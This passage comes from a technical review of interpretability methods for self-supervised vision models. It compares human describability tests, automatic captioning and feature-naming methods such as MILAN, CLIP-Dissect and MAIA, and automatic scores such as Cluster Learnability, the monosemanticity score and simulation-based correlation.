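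The reviewer also objected that a bad description can succeed because participants generalise from it. In the reviewer's example, a caption mentions the wrong food, but the other image shows a car. The simple model above underestimates the score in this case because it predicts that participants will guess whenever the phrase fits neither image. A real participant who reads "pizza" will choose a plate of salad over a car, so a description that fits none of a cluster's images could score close to 100%.

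At this reviewer's suggestion, Laina and colleagues asked people to rate the automatic captions from 1 to 5. The ratings followed a similar trend to the test scores, but the captions for some very coherent clusters were rated low because the captioning system had failed to identify fine-grained categories. Such captions could easily pass a test with random negatives, so the ratings give the objection some support. However, the ratings rely on the subjective judgment that the forced choice was meant to replace. Giving participants the description of a neighbouring cluster and measuring how far the score falls would be a more objective check.

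### Whether the model uses the property named

A good description lets people predict which images a model groups together, but the model may group them by a different property that usually appears in the same images. If a model grouped photographs by pale ground and bright light, the description "beach volleyball" could still score very well on ImageNet. Hard negatives might not expose this, because the indoor matches in the neighbouring cluster also lack sand and sunlight.

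To distinguish between the possibilities, a researcher needs images that have some of the properties but not others, such as volleyball on an indoor sand court. She can then check which cluster the model assigns them to. Editing a photograph to change only one property would make the experiment more controlled.

Even if a feature does respond to the named property, the rest of the model may make little use of it. Puri and colleagues measure this separately for language models, under the name faithfulness. They multiply a feature's activation by various factors, let the model continue a text, and record how often the concept appears. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting, then

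$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

For example, if the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 55% at the best setting, the score is 0.5. Self-supervised vision models such as DINO don't write text, so a researcher would have to measure the effect on something else, such as the predictions of a classifier trained on the representation. Even that isn't directly possible with the MoCo clusters, because they come from k-means and play no part in the model's computation.

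## Writing descriptions automatically

People could write descriptions for the 140 clusters in the 2020 study, but describing all 6,000 that SeLa and MoCo produced would have been impractical, so Laina and colleagues also tried to generate descriptions automatically. They had no collection of described clusters to train a system on, so they used a system that captions single images and looked for a way to reduce the hundreds of captions for each cluster to one.

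### Choosing one caption for a cluster

Their program first captions every image separately. A second network then turns each caption into a vector, so that captions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance $d(s, s')$ between two captions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Let $s_i$ be the caption of image $i$, and suppose that $n$ of the $N$ images belong to cluster $c$. The average distances from a caption $s$ to the captions inside and outside the cluster are

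$$d_{\text{in}}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in c} d(s, s_i), \qquad d_{\text{out}}(s) = \frac{1}{N - n} \sum_{i \notin c} d(s, s_i)$$

The description is the caption from the cluster with the lowest difference between the two:

$$D_c = \arg\min_{s} \big( d_{\text{in}}(s) - d_{\text{out}}(s) \big)$$

The first term is small for a caption that resembles the others in its cluster, and the second is large for a caption that differs from those outside it. Suppose a cluster of dogs has two candidates:

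| Candidate | Mean distance inside | Mean distance outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on grass" | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| "an animal" | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |

The program picks "a dog on grass" because it has the lowest difference. Without the outside term, it would pick "an animal", which is vague enough to be close to most captions in the cluster. But "an animal" is also fairly close to captions about cats and horses in other clusters, and the outside term penalises that.

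The chosen description is always a caption that the system wrote for one image, so the system can't combine two captions or name a shared property that no caption mentions. As a result, it described the cluster of felt objects as "tennis ball" and another cluster, whose images seem to share a black circle, as "cup of coffee".

The outside term is weaker than the example suggests. It averages over all the other clusters, so the similar ones, which a description most needs to exclude, hardly affect it. For example, 21 SeLa clusters have the caption "dogs playing in the grass". For any one of them, the other 20 hold about 0.67% of the outside captions. If the caption's distance is 0.05 to those and 0.75 to all the rest, the outside average is 0.745 instead of 0.75, a penalty of only 0.005 for fitting 20 other clusters equally well. The penalty would be much larger if the term averaged over only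 the few nearest clusters. In an automatic check based on image search, dropping the outside term made the captions only slightly worse.

The program often repeated captions, producing 2,136 different ones for SeLa's 3,000 clusters and 2,070 for MoCo's. The most frequent was "biological species perched on a branch", which it gave to 27 SeLa clusters and 36 MoCo clusters. The strange wording probably comes from Conceptual Captions, the set of captioned web images used to train the captioning system. Its makers replaced many specific names with general terms, so the system had little chance to learn the names of birds.

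### How people scored the captions

Laina and colleagues put the automatic captions through the same describability test as the handwritten descriptions, with the same clusters and query images and with random negatives. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Purity | SeLa, handwritten | SeLa, automatic | MoCo, handwritten | MoCo, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
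| 0.4–0.5 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 |

The automatic captions scored about one percentage point lower on average, a small loss for a system that had not been trained on any described clusters. However, captions that are too broad can still score well against random negatives, and the repeated captions suggest that many of the automatic ones were too broad.

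In the lowest MoCo band, the automatic captions beat the handwritten descriptions by 5.4 points, or about 32 correct answers out of 600. Each cluster had 60 answers, so raising one cluster from guessing to a perfect score would add 30 correct answers. A single badly chosen handwritten description could therefore explain nearly the whole gap. The result is no reason to think that the program generally describes incoherent clusters better than people do. In SeLa's lowest band, the handwritten descriptions were ahead by 5.5 points, perhaps because captioning systems seldom mention poor image quality.

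### Training a describer on annotated units

Captioning systems trained on single images don't learn to describe what several images have in common. Hernandez and colleagues addressed this with MILAN, a method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). For each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, they found the 15 images that activated the unit most strongly, masked everything except the regions where it was active, and asked three people to describe what those regions had in common. They then trained one network to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to a set of regions $E$, and another to estimate $p(d)$, the probability of that description regardless of the unit.

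For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The second term favours specific descriptions, much as the outside term does in the 2020 method. In an invented example, a unit is active on grass near animals. "Animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this unit and 0.05 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms and $\lambda = 0.2$, "animals" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −3.22 + 1.84 = −1.38, so the more specific description scores higher. With $\lambda = 0$, "animals" would score higher.

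One of the seven models was DINO, with 100 units from each of its 12 layers. It was the only vision transformer, so when Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on convolutional networks and tested it on transformer units, they were testing it on a self-supervised model. MILAN's descriptions scored 0.34 against people's on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a language model and gives 1 for identical texts. When MILAN was trained on one supervised network and tested on another, it scored 0.28 in one direction and 0.35 in the other, so DINO's units were about as easy for it to describe as those of a classifier it hadn't been trained on. All of these scores are rather low, and similar wording doesn't guarantee that a description would help anyone recognise new images.

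MILAN's mistakes on unfamiliar material included calling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and describing sea life as "similar color patterns". For a DINO unit active on the crowd in sports photographs, it produced "Athletes", which describes the main subject of the picture, while people correctly described the marked region. This is a serious fault in a method that explains units by where they are active.

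Hernandez and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a classifier they trained on pictures with category names printed in the corner. They used MILAN to find units whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these units raised the classifier's accuracy by 4.9 points on pictures with misleading printed names. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used such pictures to decide how many units to delete. When they decided without them, the gain was 3.1 points. The result still suggests that the descriptions had identified units that affected how the classifier responded to text.

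MILAN's main practical limit is its need for human annotations. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, points out that this need restricts MILAN on tasks beyond its own dataset. Hernandez and colleagues thought the method could be extended to clusters, but clusters would probably need their own annotations, since the 15 strongest regions for a unit are usually much more alike than 15 random members of a cluster.

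### Matching activations to a word list

CLIP can already compare an image with any phrase, which makes it possible to name units without collecting annotations. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, do this in three steps, starting from a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words:

1. Use CLIP to compute a vector $I_i$ for each image and a vector $T_j$ for each word, and record every product $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$.
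2. Run the same images through the model under study and record how strongly each one activates the unit.
3. Give the unit the word whose column in $P$ best matches the unit's activations.

The method thus resembles Network Dissection, with CLIP's scores in place of human annotations. How step 3 measures the match makes a large difference. Cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. The best of four measures adapts the formula MILAN uses. It multiplies together one factor for each image $x$,

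$$1 + p(x \in B)\,\big(p(t \mid x) - 1\big)$$

where $p(x \in B)$ is the degree to which the image counts as strongly activating and $p(t \mid x)$ is CLIP's probability for word $t$. An image that doesn't activate the unit contributes a factor of 1, whatever it shows. An image that fully counts contributes $p(t \mid x)$, so a word that fits it badly loses a lot. As in MILAN, a correction then lowers the score of words that are likely for any set of images.

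Oikarinen and Weng tested automatic descriptions on the output units of a ResNet-50 classifier, whose correct names are the ImageNet categories. They used a sentence encoder to measure the similarity between the chosen and correct names. It was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with the 20,000 most common English words, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect's score fell to 0.42 with only 3,000 common words and rose to 0.97 with the category names themselves as the word list.

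CLIP-Dissect therefore works very well when the right answer is on the list, but nobody knows what the right list would be for a self-supervised model. For example, a list of single words contains "beach" and "volleyball" but not "beach volleyball", so the two volleyball clusters could easily both be labelled "volleyball" again. A researcher can add phrases, but only ones she thinks of. Single words can also be ambiguous inputs for CLIP's text network, as "felt" is because it is also the past tense of "feel".

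The main experiments covered only two supervised classifiers. The three steps don't require a supervised model, but the most objective test does, because the output units of MoCo or DINO have no correct names. For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng had to rely on judgment, and they report that the description was a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. They also mention that the method sometimes describes a unit with a higher-level concept than it warrants. This may well be because CLIP learned from captions that mostly name objects and scenes.

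### Removing what inactive images share

A word can fit every image that activates a unit and still have nothing to do with what the unit responds to. FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to filter out such words. It uses CLIP to match a unit's most activating images with captions from a very large collection and ranks the words that those captions share. It then does the same for images that activate the unit weakly, and drops the words that appear in both sets of captions.

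Suppose the captions of the active images share "dog", "grass" and "ball", while those of the inactive images share "dog" and "grass". Subtracting the second set of words from the first leaves only "ball". If the inactive images had shown teapots and cars, all three words would have remained, so the choice of inactive images matters in the same way as the choice between random and hard negatives. Subtraction can also remove too much. If the unit is active only when a dog and a ball appear together, "ball" is an incomplete description, because a ball beside a cat would not activate the unit.

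FALCON names only the units it classes as explainable. In the self-supervised and supervised models that Kalibhat and colleagues studied, individually explainable units made up less than 20% of the representation, and describing groups of units together worked better. Leaving a unit unnamed is more honest than always giving it the best-matching name, as CLIP-Dissect does. However, we can learn little about the rest of the model from an average score over explainable units.

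### Mapping a representation into CLIP's space

The methods so far name the images that activate a unit or belong to a cluster. Another possibility is to translate the model's own vectors. Moayeri and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name Text-to-Concept. They run many images through both CLIP and the model under study and look for the matrix $A$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_I \lVert A\,\Phi(I) + b - C(I) \rVert^2$$

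where $\Phi(I)$ is the model's vector for an image and $C(I)$ is CLIP's. After that, $A\,\Phi(I) + b$ can be compared directly with the vector of any phrase. To name a cluster, one would translate its average vector. For an autoencoder feature with dictionary entry $w_k$, one would translate the direction, $A w_k$.

They found that such a simple map works surprisingly well for different vision models, including self-supervised ones. Models that had never been trained on text could classify images from category names alone, sometimes more accurately than CLIP. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model represent familiar categories in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about groupings that have no familiar name, because a classification test doesn't include any.

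The formula also suggests that the method would fail when the model records a property that CLIP's vectors do not reflect. The best map would send that property's direction to a very short vector, say of length 0.02. Because cosine similarity ignores length, some phrase will still be closest, and the feature will get a name that looks reliable but has no basis. Checking the length of $A w_k$ before reading off a name would catch some of these cases.

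*DeViL* (2023) translates a vision model's vectors into input for a language model, which writes a sentence, so no word list is needed. Trained on MILAN's annotations, it reached an average BERTScore of 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, a captioning method based on CLIP. Access to the model's own vectors doesn't seem to have helped much, at least by this measure, since ClipCap scored almost the same.

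A vision model that already shares a space with text needs no translation. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) builds each image's vector from a fixed vocabulary of text concepts. The researchers prefer this to naming autoencoder features after training, since such names may be oversimplified or too broad. But their method works only for models like CLIP, and would need a map such as $A$ to work with DINO.

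### Multimodal language models as describers

By 2025, multimodal language models could look at several images and describe in free text what the images had in common. However, *BrainExplore* (2025), which looks for interpretable patterns in human brain responses to pictures, found that these models often gave wrong or overly general answers when given several images at once. It therefore starts by captioning each image separately, as the 2020 method did. A language model then reads the captions of 16 images and proposes between 3 and 12 hypotheses about what at least half of them share. Asking for several hypotheses reduces the risk that one prominent subject hides a less obvious property that the images share.

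Chiaburu and colleagues used a similar procedure to describe autoencoder features of vision models, using captions for parts of images. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model called LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square. A language model then received the captions for five images that strongly activated the feature, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and inferred what the feature responds to. In a survey about two features, most of the 16 participants described them as "branches" and "water", much as the language model had.

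Chiaburu and colleagues scored each description by the correlation between the activations a language model predicted from it and the real ones. Over the nine combinations of autoencoder design and image set, the average works out at 0.26 for DINOv2, 0.23 for SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and 0.19 for an ordinary vision transformer. DINOv2's small lead over SigLIP is only weak evidence that training on text doesn't make features easier to describe, because the design of the autoencoder mattered far more than the vision model. For DINOv2, the average ranged from 0.10 with top-K autoencoders to 0.39 with matching pursuit, a design that selects dictionary entries one after another.

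Captions lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that most of the common words in the resulting descriptions were rather generic. They suggest giving the images directly to newer models. Gu and colleagues did so with GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model from OpenAI, which wrote a description of each feature from its top images. The same model then took their two-image prediction test, using either the description or the top images themselves. These are the percentages of correct predictions for DINOv3 and for SigLIP 2, a successor of SigLIP:

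| Images | DINOv3, description | DINOv3, top images | SigLIP 2, description | SigLIP 2, top images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 62.8 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| Cars | 61.5 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Replacing the images with words lowered accuracy every time, by under one point on ImageNet but by up to 5.9 points on birds and cars, where features concern finer details. The same model wrote and read the descriptions, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain the drop. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the concept, because the model could have matched test images to top images by general resemblance, which a description doesn't allow.

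On the bird and car images, the loss was also 1.3 to 2.3 points larger for DINOv3 than for SigLIP 2, as expected if a model trained without text had more features that are hard to put into words. This is at most weak evidence, because with about 5,000 image pairs per score, each of these differences could be due to chance, and there was practically no difference on ImageNet.

### Proposing and revising

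All these methods write a description once, from images chosen in advance. An agent built around a multimodal model can also test its description and revise it if the test fails, as a scientist would. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such agent, called MAIA. It can look up the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate or edit pictures, measure how strongly each picture activates the unit, and use the results to decide what to try next.

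This example uses the two volleyball clusters and invented numbers. The agent proposes "beach volleyball" from a unit's top images. It then generates four pictures and measures the unit's activation, which is 8.1 for beach volleyball, 0.6 for indoor volleyball, 7.7 for beach football and 1.2 for an empty beach. The agent changes the description to "people on sand", because the high value for beach football counts against "beach volleyball" and the low value for the empty beach counts against "sand". It might next test a picture of people in a sandpit away from the sea.

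Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on units from DINO, a supervised network and CLIP. MAIA's descriptions predicted the units' activations better than MILAN's and about as well as those of human experts who used the same tools. The procedure's weak point is the choice of tests. If the agent had generated only volleyball pictures, it would not have found that the description "beach volleyball" was too narrow. Generated pictures can also contain flaws that activate a unit regardless of what the pictures show.

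### Naming the picture instead of the feature

Every describer in this section learned from text that people wrote about images, so its descriptions tend to name the things people mention. A self-supervised model may group images by something else, and the description will often fit the pictures anyway. For example, matching with labels gave the name "ceiling" to DINOv3's clusters of patches near the top edge of the image. A language model would probably misdescribe these clusters too, since it would receive many patches showing ceilings and sky.

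A describer's own concepts could make its descriptions less accurate. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that was active on car crashes, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal. The most similar feature they could find in DINOv2 was not reliably active on the same pictures. Suppose a DINOv2 feature responds to crumpled metal and a researcher uses CLIP to name it. Because CLIP represents crumpled metal together with accidents, "crash" may well be the best match. That name would fit most of the top images but would wrongly imply that a cartoon of a crash activates the feature.

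Better language models won't remove this problem if they receive only the top images. Gu and colleagues found pairs of features that were active on nearly the same regions of the same images but stood for different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. A describer given only those images has no basis for describing the two features differently.

Their remedy is to change the feature and look at what happens. If $h$ is the vector of an image patch and $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, they replace $h$ with

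$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k$$

and use a decoder to turn the changed vectors back into a picture. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. For one feature, the top images and the low-activation images suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have concerned the pose of the tail or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening it turned the tail white and so pointed to the colour.

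When Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra these pictures in addition to the top- and low-activation images, its accuracy for DINOv3 features rose by 1.1 to 1.8 points on birds and cars but fell by 0.7 points on ImageNet. The pictures are also an imperfect guide to the feature, since changing a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current autoencoders and decoders.

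In a related method from 2026, Ferrando and colleagues change a feature inside the vision part of a multimodal model and have the language part describe the effect. This avoids the decoder, but it requires a language model that can already use the vision model's vectors. For DINO, someone would first have to train that connection on images with text, and the descriptions would leave out any information the connection didn't learn to pass on.

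## Replacing human judges with automatic scores

Laina and colleagues tested 140 of the 6,000 clusters from SeLa and MoCo, and testing all of them with as many trials per cluster would take about half a million trials. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that a program can compute without human participants. Some scores replace a person who learns a concept from examples, and others replace one who reads a description. These scores predict how people would answer, so they need to be checked against people's actual answers, but most have had little such checking.

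### Scores in place of learnability

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, took up the idea of learnability from the 2020 study and put a nearest-neighbour classifier in the participant's place. They cluster a model's vectors with k-means and split the images into a training part and a validation part. The classifier gives each validation image the cluster number of the most similar training image. Cluster Learnability is the share it gets right:

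$$\mathrm{CL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}_i\big]$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the k-means cluster of validation image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's prediction, and the bracket is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the number of clusters, since a single cluster would give 100% and a separate cluster for each image would give almost 0%. Lu and colleagues recommend using the square root of the number of images, which is about 224 clusters for 50,000 images.

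They computed the score for 28 self-supervised models trained on ImageNet. Its correlation with the models' ImageNet accuracy was 0.74. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they added a measure of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe how the vectors vary. Intrinsic dimension alone had a correlation of only 0.12. So the combined score is a good way to choose a model when no labels are available.

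It is much less clear that Cluster Learnability predicts what people can learn. The classifier uses the model's vectors, which a person looking at the images doesn't have. K-means and the nearest-neighbour rule also use the same distances, so clusters that are well separated in the model's space score highly whatever the images look like. DINOv3's clusters of patches near the top edge of the image would probably be easy for the classifier, but a person who saw only the patches would have few clues to their position. Lu and colleagues checked their score against accuracy, not against human answers.

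Automatic scores for single units can be checked against a large set of human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues released more than 130,000 responses with their 2023 comparison of nine models so that others could develop such scores. Each response includes the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score rates a unit without new human answers and correlates well with the existing ones. According to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, it also ranks the models in the same order as the human test. The workshop version of the paper reports that a new experiment with people confirmed the score's predictions.

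This is better support than most automatic scores have, but the score can only be as good as the human answers it reproduces. Colin and colleagues showed that people in this kind of test do better than chance even with uninformative examples. A program that closely matches people's answers will also match the ones they reached by elimination. None of the nine models had learned from images alone, so the agreement would need checking again for DINO.

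Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a feature by how similar the images that activate it are. A separate vision model provides a vector for each image, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. If $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the monosemanticity score is the average similarity weighted by activation:

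$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides the numerator by $N(N-1)$, the number of pairs of images, instead of by the sum of the weights. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on ten of 1,000 images and 0 on the others, and the ten images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a weighted average of 0.9, but the printed formula gives about 0.00008. The scores in the paper reach 1.00, which fits the weighted average but not the printed formula.

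To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the top images of two features and asked which set was more focused on one concept. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from 71 people. The majority answer matched the score 79.0% of the time, averaged with equal weight across score differences from 0 to 0.9. Agreement was 93.5% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9 but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore distinguish a clear feature from a mixed one, but it is nearly useless for ranking features with similar scores. Participants judged how uniform the images looked and were never asked to recognise a new example of the concept.

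A score based on image similarity can miss concepts that people would recognise. A feature for felt, for example, might be active on toys, hats and slippers. If the judging model represents images mainly by object, it will rate these pictures as dissimilar and the feature will score low, although a person may recognise the material at once. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 to judge features of CLIP. Using it to judge the features of DINOv2 itself, a self-supervised model, would be partly circular, because two images would count as similar when the model under test represents them alike.

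### Finding or making images that fit a description

Laina and colleagues also wanted a quick way to compare descriptions before paying people to read them. Their program enters a cluster's description into an image search engine, takes ten of the results, and runs them through SeLa. If the description is good, SeLa should put the new images in that cluster.

They report how often the right cluster is SeLa's first choice for an image, how often it is among the first five, and the result of a binary comparison. In the comparison, the program pairs an image found for the cluster with one found for another cluster, and checks whether SeLa gives the right one a higher probability of belonging. These are the percentages for all 3,000 SeLa clusters:

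| Search query | First choice | First five | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption chosen by the full formula | 7.88 | 20.29 | 91.18 |
| Caption chosen without the outside term | 7.64 | 19.10 | 89.48 |
| Caption chosen by word overlap | 6.12 | 16.06 | 87.77 |
| Most typical image of the cluster | 4.05 | 17.41 | 86.00 |
| Random image of the cluster | 4.83 | 12.83 | 82.50 |

The outside term, which favours captions unlike those of other clusters, adds 1.7 points to the binary score. The score's standard deviation over ten random choices of the wrong images was only 0.07, so the choice of images does not explain the gain. But the gain is small, and it is only 0.24 points on the stricter first-choice measure.

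The same captions score 91% on one measure and 8% on another because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The binary comparison is as lenient as a forced choice with random negatives. On the first-choice measure, the correct cluster has to rank above 2,999 others for an image, and guessing would be right only 0.03% of the time. A very high score would require perfect captions, but the captioning program wrote only 2,136 different ones for the 3,000 clusters. Clusters with the same caption get the same search results, and SeLa has only one first choice for each image, so the average could not exceed 2,136/3,000, or 71%.

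The stricter measure separates handwritten descriptions from automatic captions more clearly than the test with people did. For the SeLa clusters that people had seen, handwritten descriptions led to the right first choice 18.35% of the time and automatic captions 12.57%. In the forced choice with people, handwritten descriptions were only about one point ahead on average. They were probably more specific, which makes little difference against random negatives. Laina and colleagues call the check a weak test, and it also depends on the search engine. A search for "low quality photo", for example, may well return sharp pictures from articles about photography.

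*CoSy* avoids the search engine by generating the images. The program gives the description to a text-to-image model, runs the results through the network, and compares the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026), a method that also generates images while it looks for a description, uses CoSy's score for evaluation. One version of the score is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control images:

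$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{A}_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

This rewards different descriptions than the forced choice does. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 2 on every picture of a dog and 0 on everything else. Of the control photographs, 10% show dogs and 30% show other animals, so the control mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. A fifth of the dogs are terriers, and a quarter of the pictures generated for "animal" show dogs. The last column applies the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$ for a forced choice with random negatives.

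| Description | Mean activation, generated images | CoSy score | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| "Terrier" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| "Animal" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 83% |

CoSy, like the test that Puri and colleagues use for text, does not penalise descriptions that are too narrow, so "terrier" scores as high as "dog" when "dog" is correct. The forced choice penalises "terrier" heavily, but it penalises "animal", which is too broad, only mildly. A researcher who used CoSy and the forced choice together would catch descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow.

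Generated images also differ from photographs in ways that have nothing to do with the description. If a unit responds to unnaturally smooth surfaces, almost any description will get a high score against a control set of photographs. Images generated from unrelated descriptions would be a better control for this.

### Predicting activations from a description

A more demanding test is to predict how strongly a feature responds to particular parts of new images from its description alone. OpenAI researchers introduced this kind of score for language models in 2023, with one language model simulating a reader of the description. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in 2026. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, the procedure is as follows:

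1. Caption each image's 16 squares and have a language model describe the feature, as explained earlier, using five of the ten images with the highest average activation.
2. Give the same language model its description and the captions for ten new images, without their activations. Five are the remaining top images and five are random. The model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 squares.
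3. Compute the correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the true activations $t_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

One DINOv2 feature, described as "green vegetation" with some detail about leaves and grass, scored 0.76 even though the prediction in several squares was 9 where the true value was 5. The correlation is unaffected by such errors of scale because it depends only on whether the predictions rise and fall with the activations.

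These are the average scores for DINOv2, by type of autoencoder and set of images. ImageNet-100 is a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and Caltech-101 is an older collection of object photographs.

| Autoencoder | CUB (birds) | ImageNet-100 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty term | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Top-K | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The low scores for top-K autoencoders may not apply to top-K autoencoders in other studies. Chiaburu and colleagues let 20% of the 12,288 features be active at once, or about 2,460, whereas Colin and colleagues used 38. Their matching-pursuit autoencoders had 100 active features. The averages also cover only 200 features per autoencoder, the ones with the highest mean activation among those active often enough. The other features could be easier or harder to describe.

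The score depends on the simulator as well as on the feature. For one autoencoder on DINOv2, the average score was 0.20 when the simulator was a language model with 2 billion parameters, 0.35 with 12 billion, and 0.33 with 26 billion. The features were the same each time, so a low score may result from a weak language model, poor captions or an unclear feature.

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares and repeated the test with the 12-billion-parameter model. The average fell from 0.35 to −0.01. So the captions contain information about the activations, and the procedure does not produce a positive average without it.

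The control doesn't measure how much the description contributed. Five of the ten test images are top images for the same feature, so they probably have something in common, unlike the random ones. If "branch" keeps turning up in the captions, a language model could predict high values for those squares whatever the description was. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates structural shortcuts in the data behind such scores for language models. For images, a simple safeguard would be to repeat the test with the same pictures and a different feature's description, and to report how far the score falls.

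### A check on 14 images

In their survey about the features for branches and water, Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to do the simulator's task. Both features came from a matching-pursuit autoencoder trained on DINOv2's vectors for bird photographs. Participants described each feature from five images with its activations marked, then rated each square of ten new images as low, medium or high. This took about 25 minutes. Of the 21 participants, the team kept the 16 who had written a usable description of at least one feature.

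Six of the 20 test images had no activation anywhere, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations was undefined for them. For each of the other 14, Chiaburu and colleagues computed this correlation once for the language model's predictions and once for people's. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval extends from almost no relationship to a very close one, and they acknowledge that the estimate is imprecise.

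The interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the 14 images as independent when they come from only two features. The language model scored 0.88 on water and 0.66 on branches, while people scored 0.63 and 0.51. Since both did better on water, the correlation would tend to be positive even if, within each feature, they did poorly on different images.

Using the score to compare features requires knowing whether people find high-scoring features easier than low-scoring ones. On that question, the study shows little more than that the procedure can work. It has only two data points, and two judges who ranked two features at random would agree half the time. Both features were also clear, so the check provides no evidence about features with a score of 0.1, of which there seem to be many.

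### When scores disagree

Scores that all measure how well people understand features should agree with each other. Across their 27 autoencoders, Chiaburu and colleagues compared the simulation score with six other measures, including the monosemanticity score, reconstruction accuracy, the share of active features, and the similarity between dictionary entries. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and none of those pairs included the simulation score or the monosemanticity score. The correlation between those two scores, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.33. With 27 autoencoders, that is compatible with no relationship.

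The two scores even ranked autoencoder features and DINOv2's raw units in opposite orders. On bird photographs, the autoencoder features had higher simulation scores at all four layers that the team examined, though the difference was negligible at the earliest layer, while the raw units had higher monosemanticity scores at all four. By contrast, Pach and colleagues had found that autoencoder features had far higher monosemanticity scores than raw units in CLIP.

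Part of this disagreement probably comes from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed version of the monosemanticity score, which divides by the number of all image pairs, so a feature active on few images scores near zero however similar those images are. Their scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, far below those of Pach and colleagues. For every combination of vision model and image set, autoencoders with half their features active scored highest, followed by those with 20% and then those with 0.8%. The printed formula would produce this order even if all the features were equally clear. Chiaburu and colleagues instead note that their autoencoders learned from patch vectors and the earlier ones from whole-image vectors, which may also matter.

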